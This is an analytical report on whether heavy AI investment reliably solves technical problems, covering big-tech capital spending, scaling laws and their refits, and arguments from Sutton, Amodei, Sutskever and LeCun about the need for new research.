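# Do large AI investments reliably produce solved problems? Spending, research breakthroughs and the evidence from mathematics

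## What is claimed, and what would count as a solved problem?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, and they underlie most of what companies now sell as artificial intelligence. A few American technology firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the computing power behind these models. Some investors and researchers think that effort on this scale tends to overcome the models' remaining limitations. Others think that certain limitations can be overcome only with new ideas, which firms cannot simply buy. This report asks whether the record shows that large investments in AI reliably produce solved problems.

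AI's record so far is uneven. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. AI has done much worse at some ordinary tasks. The best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, gave the right time in 50.1% of cases, against 90.1% for people, according to UNU, the United Nations University. Robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, such as folding clothes or washing dishes, reports Lynch (2026) in *Inside the AI Index*, a summary of Stanford University's yearly AI survey. Those figures date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better. But in the same month as the Riemann proof, the blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, still found AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

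### How a language model works

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, a computer feeds the model text and has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The computer then compares the prediction with the token that follows in the text and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into the model, so what it can do after pretraining depends on the final values of its parameters.

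Engineers measure the effort as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the computer works out the correction. A model with one trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and need less.) According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, though the leading laboratories have stopped disclosing theirs, while training compute has kept rising.

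After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not especially good at finishing a task. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, each attempt is scored, and training makes the steps behind high-scoring attempts more likely. This is easiest to do on a large scale when a program can do the scoring, for example by comparing a numerical answer with the right one, running a piece of software against its tests, or checking a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Training with such automatic checks is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. There is no such check for planning a wedding, one of the tasks that Understanding AI suggests models might continue to struggle with.

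A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but it still uses computing power, called inference compute, to produce each answer. It uses more when it reasons at length before answering or tries the same problem many times. If a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. That helps the user only if a verifier, a program or model that judges answers, can pick out a correct attempt. This is possible for proofs written in Lean, but not for tasks such as planning a wedding.

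### How much money, and what it buys

Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta account for much of the spending. Their combined capital expenditure, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines, was about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). In January 2026, their plans for the year totaled over $640 billion. After the autumn earnings reports, the planned total was $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is 76–80% more than in 2025. It is also roughly three times what the four spent in 2024, according to *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (International Business Times, 2026), which cites The New York Times.

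The plans were slightly higher in July, at up to $745 billion. Fitzgerald attributes the cut to Microsoft, whose outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief told analysts demand still exceeded supply. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending is likely to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

Figures for the money already spent differ by a few per cent. Fitzgerald puts spending in the first nine months of 2026 at over $515 billion. A Turkish market report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), puts it at $496.7 billion, up from $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Part of the gap is probably due to leased equipment, which Fitzgerald includes for Amazon.

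Most of this spending goes on chips and the data centres that house them. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centres. The servers and networking equipment have useful lives of about six years, and the data centres last from seven to forty. The Turkish report also includes electrical supply and cooling. Lynch reports that the power capacity of AI data centres has reached 29.6 gigawatts, about New York state's peak demand.

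The $700 billion includes spending that is not aimed at overcoming what AI cannot do, and omits some that is. Amazon's total includes things other than computing, and the cloud companies rent much of their hardware to customers, who may use it to run a website or to have an existing model answer questions. Capital expenditure also leaves out most of researchers' pay, since firms usually record salaries as running costs. It covers the chips used in experiments, but not the staff time or electricity. Adding the $581.7 billion that Lynch gives for global corporate investment in AI in 2025 would count some spending twice, because that figure measures money going into companies, some of which then spend it on the same chips and data centres.

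An investment can lose money and still solve the technical problem, or earn a good return from models whose weaknesses remain. Profitability therefore does not settle the technical question, though it does affect how long firms can keep spending at the present rate. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an expert panel, which assesses the state of AI every five years for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study (AI100), concluded in November 2026 that "AI is not yet paying its way". *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (The Financial Express, 2026) cites a Reuters analysis showing that, in the first nine months of the year, the capital spending of the four firms and Oracle exceeded the cash their businesses generated for the first time since 2011.

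### Three strengths of the claim

People who believe that money solves problems in AI may have quite different claims in mind, and different evidence would refute them.

The weak claim is that spending more on building and running models raises their measured performance. It would be refuted if, after several large increases in spending, scores stayed flat on new tests where higher scores were still possible. Recently, scores and spending have both risen sharply. Lynch reports that the success rate of agents (models that act through software tools) on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical computer tasks, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% by the spring of 2026. Corporate investment in AI more than doubled over 2025. This does not show that spending caused the improvement, since developers were also changing their methods. Some gains need no further training. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich,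 2026) cites a controlled study in which researchers changed only the tools, context and feedback available to GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, and its success rate on 100 programming tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5%. A fair test of the weak claim has to hold these other factors constant.

The middle claim is that most of the limits people name will be overcome within a few years of heavy investment. Benaich, who discloses that he invests in AI companies, comes close to this claim when he expects "many of today's weaknesses to be learned away", though "many" is a weaker claim than "most". To test the middle claim, someone would have to list the limits named at a given date, fix a test for each, wait perhaps five years and count how many had been overcome. If fewer than half of those that attracted heavy investment had been, the claim would be false.

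It is easy to make the mistake of listing AI's supposed limits only after some have been overcome. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the AI100 panel names the creative industries, mathematics and software development as fields once believed to be beyond AI's reach and now being transformed. These successes were picked with hindsight, so they don't show how many comparable limits remain. Lynch's list of tasks on which AI lagged in the spring included learning from video, multi-step planning and financial analysis. Sceptics can also cheat by redefining a limit after a model has passed the test for it.

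The strong claim is that enough spending can overcome any limit. In principle one counterexample would disprove it, but in practice a defender can answer every failure by calling for more money, so the claim can't be tested until someone specifies an amount. "Enough" could even mean what the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined, an AI agent that turned the solar system into computing hardware to prove a single theorem. Taken literally, the strong claim is false whatever the amount, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Its defenders presumably mean tasks that skilled people can already do, or problems that a feasible machine could solve. The evidence against this narrower version would be a limit that held through several tenfold increases in the money spent on overcoming it, and the evidence would be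 stronger if a cheap new idea then overcame the limit.

The answer also depends on what "spending" covers. Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data or parameters with largely the same method. A research breakthrough is a new method that produces results the old method could not have produced at a feasible cost. If "spending" means scaling alone, then a breakthrough that overcomes a limit is evidence against the claim. If it includes researchers' salaries and the cost of their experiments, the same breakthrough may be evidence for it. The AI100 panel's view shows why the distinction matters. According to Constantin, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that the approach is running short of good new data and that computing power for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms,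 smaller models and more time to reason.

### What "solved" and "reliably" mean

All these claims need a standard for when a limit has fallen, and at least three are in use.

One standard is benchmark saturation. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and it is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. This standard is easy to apply, and the date on which models meet it can be identified. Models now meet it faster than any of the other standards. Benaich observes that benchmarks meant to last for years are nearing their ceilings within months.

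A more demanding standard is reliability in practice. By this standard, a problem is solved when people can hand over the real work, in the conditions in which it comes up, and get results about as dependable as a competent person's. Evidence for this is scarcer. According to Lynch, a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI found that nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data.

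The remaining standard is acceptance by experts in the field. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it awards its million-dollar prizes, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* explains. A computer can certify every step of a proof long before that, and before any person understands the argument. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) singled out one AI proof because human experts had worked through it, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs.

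Programming shows how a problem can be solved in only one sense. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software faults, rose from 60% to near 100% in a single year, according to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. That meets the first standard for a solved problem. But the same report gives a score of 77.3% on Terminal-Bench, which means that agents failed at more than one in five practical computer tasks, and an employer who delegated such work would still have had to check it.

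Judging whether AI solves problems reliably requires its success rate over all attempts, including failures. A demonstration shows that a system can do something once, and a few selected successes show little more. The success rate need not be 100% to be good enough, because people fail too. On OSWorld, a test of operating an ordinary computer, the best score in 2025 was 66.3% and the human baseline was 72.35%, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Reliability is harder to achieve on long tasks. If any mistake ruins a 20-step job, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes the job only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To finish nine jobs in ten, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

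The success rate of the investments also depends on the number of attempts. In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released 706 mathematical results at once, by Understanding AI's count. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many problems the company's models attempted. For the spending as a whole, the attempts are all the technical limits that firms have spent large sums trying to overcome, including those in projects that they later dropped without an announcement.

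## Why expect spending to overcome technical limits?

People who expect spending to overcome AI's limits have two separate arguments. The technical argument is that AI systems improve predictably as developers use more computing power, so a firm can buy improvement by buying computing power. The economic argument is that when many rich firms chase a very large prize, one of them will probably find something that works, and the others will copy it. This second argument doesn't depend on any particular method, so it might still hold if adding computing power stopped working. Adding computing power might also keep working after investors had stopped paying for it.

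### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known statement of the technical argument is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit large amounts of computation end up beating methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. He names two such general methods, search, in which a program tries many possible moves or solutions and compares the results, and learning, in which the program adjusts itself to data or experience.

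In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The result dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to give programs a human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, and that work proved irrelevant once programs searched on a large scale and learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that needed much more computation.

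Sutton argues that researchers treat the available computing power as fixed because it changes little during a typical project. Building human knowledge into their programs then looks like the only way to improve them, and it does help at first. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and programs full of hand-built knowledge are poorly suited to using more of it.

These cases are weaker evidence for spending than they may seem. Sutton chose them after he knew which methods had succeeded, and he lists no computation-heavy method that failed, so a reader can't tell how often such methods succeed. Success in Go also required more than faster computers. Sutton says learning from self-play was important, though learning had played little part in the 1997 chess victory.

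The essay is about falling computation prices rather than growing budgets, and in 2026 computation has become more expensive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, reports that the price of renting AI chips at short notice has risen by more than 40% since February. Google reportedly pays SpaceX about twice that price for a large block of chips. The shortage may pass, but while it lasts, each extra dollar buys less computation.

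Sutton himself does not think that language models only need more money. He now estimates that they amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, and has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

### Scaling laws

Sutton's essay has no formula for how much improvement a given amount of computation buys. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied one. They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and recorded each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. (For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero.)

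"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, follows a power law in which each tenfold increase in well-used compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and each doubling lowers it by about 3.4%. The design of the network made little difference, and changing its proportions by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss. The paper reported no sign of the trend ending but noted that it must flatten eventually.

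This regularity is the strongest part of the technical argument. A firm can train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before paying to train it. Few research projects can offer investors a comparable forecast.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at Google's DeepMind and fitted a more detailed formula:

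L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word comes next.
- A/N^α is the extra error that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra error that comes from training on a limited amount of text.

The researchers chose the values of E, A, B, α and β that best matched their results, and got E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. An E of 1.69 means even a perfect predictor would be about as uncertain as a person choosing between five equally likely tokens (e^1.69 ≈ 5.4). More spending can reduce only the other two terms, which together make up the reducible error.

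To halve the reducible error with the least compute, a developer has to halve both terms. Halving A/N^0.34 takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters. Halving B/D^0.28 takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9, times as much text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so it has to rise by a factor of 7.7 × 11.9, or about 90. In general, the reducible error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power αβ/(α + β), which is 0.154 here.

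That factor of 90 is probably too high. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the formula's published values fitted them badly. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also made the fit worse. With the corrected values, halving the reducible error takes about 49 times the compute. A separate fit to a different collection of web text, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), implies nearly the same factor.

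| Fit | α | β | Parameters | Text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | × 7.7 | × 11.9 | × 91 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | × 7.3 | × 6.7 | × 49 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | × 7.1 | × 7.1 | × 51 |

*Increases needed to halve the reducible error, calculated from each fit.*

The general form of the law seems fairly robust. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that it also fits diffusion models, which generate text by a different process, with similar exponents. Long extrapolations are less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula described the original data well, but that when researchers fitted it to smaller runs, its predictions for larger ones got worse as the gap in compute grew. The largest models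 behind the 2022 fit had about 16 billion parameters, compared with about a trillion in recent models.

Even if the law holds, steady gains require exponentially growing budgets. At constant prices, and with the corrected values, a developer who had spent $1 billion on a training run would need $49 billion to halve the reducible error and $2.4 trillion to halve it again. Each halving would also require about seven times as much text, and good new text is already running short.

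Cheaper computation has partly offset this so far. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites estimates that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year while their cost has grown 2.4-fold. At those rates, halving the reducible error would take just under three years and make a run about twelve times as expensive. The paper also cites an analysis which found that a run with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is technically feasible by 2030. That run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and, by the corrected formula, leave about a fifth of GPT-4's reducible error.

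### From predicting text to doing a job

Customers pay for useful work, not for low loss, so the technical argument also needs lower loss to bring new abilities, and on average it does. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and text in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Their fitted formula, with its faulty values, gave a smaller optimal size of about 40 billion parameters, compared with Chinchilla's 70 billion. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, which was more than seven points above Gopher. The improvement came from dividing the same training compute better between parameters and text. Shah and colleagues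 cite later work that found average scores across many benchmarks to be fairly predictable from compute.

Individual abilities are much harder to predict. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in high-school mathematics (31.9% against 23.7%) but lower in college mathematics (32% against 37%). The college section has only about 100 questions, so the lower score may be due to chance. Still, nobody could have predicted either difference from the formula, which covers only the average error over all kinds of text.

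An ability can also appear suddenly while the underlying errors decline smoothly. On a 20-step job like the one in the previous section, a model that improves from 90% to 99% accuracy per step goes from finishing about 12% of jobs to about 82%. So we can't use a scaling law for loss to predict when a model will be able to do a particular job unless we also know how success at that job depends on loss.

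### The big blob of compute

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, is probably the most prominent believer in the technical argument. He set it out in 2017, two years before Sutton's essay, in a document for colleagues at OpenAI called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Roose published the first ten pages in *The Essay That Started the AI Race* in the autumn of 2026. Amodei argued that researchers were being too clever, and that intelligent behaviour comes mostly from giving a large, loosely structured mass of computation the right training. He compared it to making snowflakes. Nobody can build one from bits of ice with tweezers, but snowflakes form by themselves in a chamber with enough water and the right temperature and pressure.

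Roose thinks the document may have started the AI race, because it led OpenAI to scale up its language models. It is better evidence than Sutton's examples in one respect, because Amodei wrote it before the results came in. There is still a selection effect, since a memo backing a failed idea would be much less likely to be published.

Amodei still holds the hypothesis. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he said that new techniques don't "matter very much" and that only about seven things do. They include raw compute, the quantity, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that can keep guiding a model as it grows. The rest help keep the calculations numerically stable. He has since told the Financial Times "We don't see anything slowing down", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no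 end to the rainbow"*. Amodei's company raises money based on this view, which is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

Patel objected that the public scaling laws describe pretraining, and that nobody has published an equivalent law for reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that Anthropic sees the same pattern in reinforcement learning. He said other companies have reported that scores on mathematics contests rise log-linearly with training time, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. He said the same holds for a wide range of other tasks. If he's right, the technical argument covers more than text prediction, but steady gains still require exponentially more training. Outsiders can't check the claim about other tasks without Anthropic's data.

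The hypothesis also has a narrower scope than its name suggests, because training needs an objective as well as compute, and a firm can't always buy an objective. Amodei mentioned that mathematics and programming offer objective rewards, whereas other tasks depend on more subjective ones. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton similarly says that discovery requires a system that can test its own ideas and keep the good ones, and he credits AlphaProof, which writes checkable proofs, with this ability. The technical argument is therefore strongest for tasks with a dependable verifier, because other tasks first need a good way of scoring the work.

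Amodei doesn't claim to know which advances will come when, either. He told Patel that the overall pace of progress had been roughly what he expected, but that he wasn't sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code".

### Many teams and a large prize

The economic argument starts from the number of attempts that spending can fund. Suppose ten teams each try a different way around a technical limit, and each has a 20% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Rivals can then copy the winner, so one success is enough to overcome the limit for the whole industry.

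The potential payoff from automating work could lead investors to keep funding attempts after earlier ones fail. Shah and colleagues point out that pay for labour makes up more than half of the world's economic output, which creates an enormous incentive to automate. World output is over $100 trillion a year, so sales worth just 2% of labour income would exceed $1 trillion. If success would be worth $5 trillion and an attempt costs $200 billion, the attempt is worth making whenever its chance of success is above 4%. An investor who lowered their estimate of that chance from 20% to 10% after a failure would still have good reason to fund another attempt.

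This argument assumes that the teams' chances of success are independent. If all ten teams try the same idea and it has a 20% chance of working, the chance that any of them succeeds is still only 20%. Something like this happened before Chinchilla. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra compute on bigger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the text. GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG came from different developers and ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, yet all four trained on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that models of this kind were far too large for the amount of text, a mistake the developers had copied from one another.

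Copying later helped to correct the error. Besiroglu and colleagues note that other groups confirmed in 2023 and 2024 that a model's parameters and its training text should grow at roughly the same rate. Rivals do pick up good ideas quickly, but here several well-funded teams kept making the same error until one of them ran the experiments that exposed it.

Today's teams may not be very independent either. Shah and colleagues expect the success of current methods to reduce investment in alternatives, which are riskier, take longer and might leave existing data centres underused. They concede that rising costs also give firms a reason to look for something cheaper, but they expect the great majority of research money to stay with current methods. The number of serious competitors may be shrinking as well. Patel (2026), *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, a conversation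 with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, discusses how those companies could outbid everyone else for computing power because they earn more from it. Two very rich laboratories might fund many different projects, but they would make fewer independent decisions about which ideas to try.

The funding may also not last. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Hutcheson uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate constraint on computing power. But firms commit to buying computing power long before they know what they will earn from it. Amodei said that nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy if it bought $1 trillion of computing power and its revenue came to $800 billion, in remarks quoted by The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*. Even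 if the company were right about the technology, being a year early could ruin it. One bankruptcy need not end the effort, because another firm could buy the chips and carry on, but several at once might scare off the investors needed for the next attempt.

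## Why do some researchers say that certain obstacles need basic research?

Most researchers who doubt that money will overcome AI's remaining limits accept that scaling has worked well so far. But they think some limits come from how language models learn or what they learn from. If they are right, spending more on the same method would leave those limits in place, or reduce them only at an unaffordable cost.

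### How many researchers doubt scaling

People who make this case often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. In it, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Ticong (2025), in *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, describes the result more broadly, reporting that 76% of AI researchers dismissed AGI as an unrealistic goal with existing technology. The article's headline also leaves out the words about existing technology. AAAI received 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from people in universities. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical of the field.

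The answer is very weak evidence about any single limit, because AGI would require many abilities at once. Suppose a respondent thought it required ten abilities and gave scaling an 85% chance of producing each one, independently. That respondent would put the chance of getting all ten at about 20% (0.85¹⁰) and would answer "unlikely", even while thinking that scaling would probably overcome any given limit. It is also unclear whether "current approaches" included models that reason at length before answering, which were only a few months old at the time. According to Ticong, respondents thought AI fell short in complex reasoning, adapting to new situations and understanding cause and effect. Whether more spending can fix such weaknesses depends on what causes them.

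### Running out of text

The easiest argument to quantify is about training data. By the corrected formula in the previous section, halving a model's reducible error takes about seven times as much text. Firms can't increase their supply of human writing nearly as much as their supply of chips.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. The Chinese technology company Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them machine-generated. The whole stock is about eight times that, which is enough to halve the reducible error once more. Halving it a second time would take about 50 times as much text as Qwen3 used, or 1,800 trillion tokens, which is well above the 1,000 trillion at the top of Epoch's wide range of uncertainty.

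The AI100 panel gave the same warning about data in November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-member panel, which included the computer scientists Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker, according to Constantin. The panel is concerned that new, high-quality data may be scarcer than the total amount of data suggests. More than half of new online content may now come from AI, and owners of good data are restricting access to it, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*. Training on AI-written text can make models worse. A model tends to produce rare words and facts less often than people do, so a second model trained on its output gets fewer examples of them, and a third trained on the second's output gets fewer still.

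Developers have several ways around the shortage. They can train on the same text more than once, though Epoch's estimate already allows for this. They can have models write training text, but Stanford HAI found in its 2026 index that synthetic data still was not replacing real data in pretraining. They can also rely more on reinforcement learning, which needs tasks and a way to score the results rather than more human prose.

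Better methods may also extract more from the same text. In November 2026, according to thezvi, OpenAI published figures on how its pretraining perplexity, another way of expressing a model's loss, had improved over time. A steady fall in perplexity would suggest that the data shortage has not yet stopped pretraining from improving, but outsiders could not tell from it how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from extra text or computing power.

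The panel expects models to gain from more time to reason, so it does not predict that progress will stop. Inference compute also costs money, so the panel is partly describing a change in what firms buy. Smith reports that the panel also says few people predicted where AI would be today. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), Wooldridge gave a talk on the report in which he asked why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling would take the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. Past underestimates don't make more text available, but they are a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that developers won't find a substitute for it.

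### Learning from too many examples

Ilya Sutskever thinks the problem is how much data the models need. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist while it scaled up its language models, so he is familiar with what scaling can do. He now runs a research company called Safe Superintelligence (SSI).

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that AI researchers tried many ideas from 2012 to 2020, then spent about five years scaling up one recipe, pretraining. He said companies liked the recipe because it was a low-risk way to invest. But data is finite, and he didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He concluded that the field had returned to an age of research, "just with big computers".

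Sutskever thinks the most fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to cases they have not seen. By a common estimate, a child takes in fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, so Qwen3's training text was hundreds of thousands of times larger. Sutskever says that a teenager knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the same mistakes. He gives the example of a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix one in a program, then brings back the first when told about the second.

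He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because that student's talent extends beyond contests. Developers train models like the first student, with every contest problem they can find and then variations on those problems.

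Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning than AI models do, which researchers could in principle discover. His evidence is that people learn mathematics and programming from few examples. He accepts that evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, gave people a head start in vision and movement because our ancestors needed the same skills, and perhaps pretraining merely makes up for that. He thinks this explanation is much less plausible for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He has ideas about what the better method is but would not discuss them. He also said that human neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, in which case some of the advantage would come from computing power.

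Sutskever's argument gives good reason to think that a better method exists, but it is less successful at showing that the current method can't reach the same results by brute force. A firm trains a model once and can then run millions of copies, so training can be worthwhile even if it would be absurdly long for one person. Inefficient learning becomes an obstacle only where examples are scarce or expensive, or where a job keeps changing after training ends. Sutskever concedes something similar about value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going and would let a model learn from a mistake before the task ends. He expects them to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but says that developers could achieve the same things without them, only more slowly.

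Three days after the interview appeared, Sutskever wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The Decoder describes this as walking back his comments, though he had already told Patel that a hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference. Rising benchmark scores are therefore consistent with his position. It would count against his position if more of the same training alone produced a model that learned unfamiliar work from a few examples about as well as a person does.

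He also argues that research needs less computing power than scaling does. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that revived interest in neural networks, used two graphics chips. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel pointed out that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Even so, in July 2026 his company made a deal with the chip maker Nvidia that both firms said would increase its computing capacity tenfold, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. He said the company's research concerned "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

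### Predicting text and understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and used to lead AI research at Meta, thinks language models are trained on the wrong objective. He left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI. In Seoul in October 2026, he said the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, not language models, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He argued that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict.

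Video is harder to predict than text partly because it has far more possible continuations. A language model can give a probability to each of the 100,000 or so tokens that might come next, but no computer could do the same for every possible next second of video. Much of the detail in video, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree, is also unpredictable and doesn't matter.

LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that predicts what will happen next and what effect an action would have. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* describes the design behind it, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). A conventional generative model tries to reconstruct a scene in detail. A JEPA system turns the scene into a list of numbers that captures its main features, and makes its predictions about that summary. In a version that takes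 actions into account, training reduces the error

‖P(f(x), a) − f(y)‖²

Here x is the present scene, y is the scene that follows, and a is the action taken in between. The network f summarizes each scene, and the network P predicts the next summary from the present one. If a car drives past a tree, f can keep the car's position and discard the leaves. Training also needs a safeguard, because if f gave every scene the same summary, P could predict it perfectly and the system would learn nothing.

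LeCun's main evidence is that nobody has built a robot that can do new tasks without training, or a car that can drive itself anywhere and in all conditions, while a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. The comparison exaggerates how quickly people learn, because a teenager starts driving lessons with years of practice at seeing and moving, and a brain that evolved for both. Sutskever, who discussed the comparison with Patel, thought his own ability to recognise cars had been good enough for driving when he was five.

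LeCun has also underestimated what text can teach. In a 2022 podcast interview, he predicted that even an extremely powerful model trained on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering questions of this kind correctly. He could fairly reply that describing a movement is much easier than controlling a robot arm. But a critic who wrongly predicts one limit should lose some credibility when predicting the next. Many developers now also train their models on images and video, so an argument against predicting words alone does not apply to everything a technology firm might scale up.

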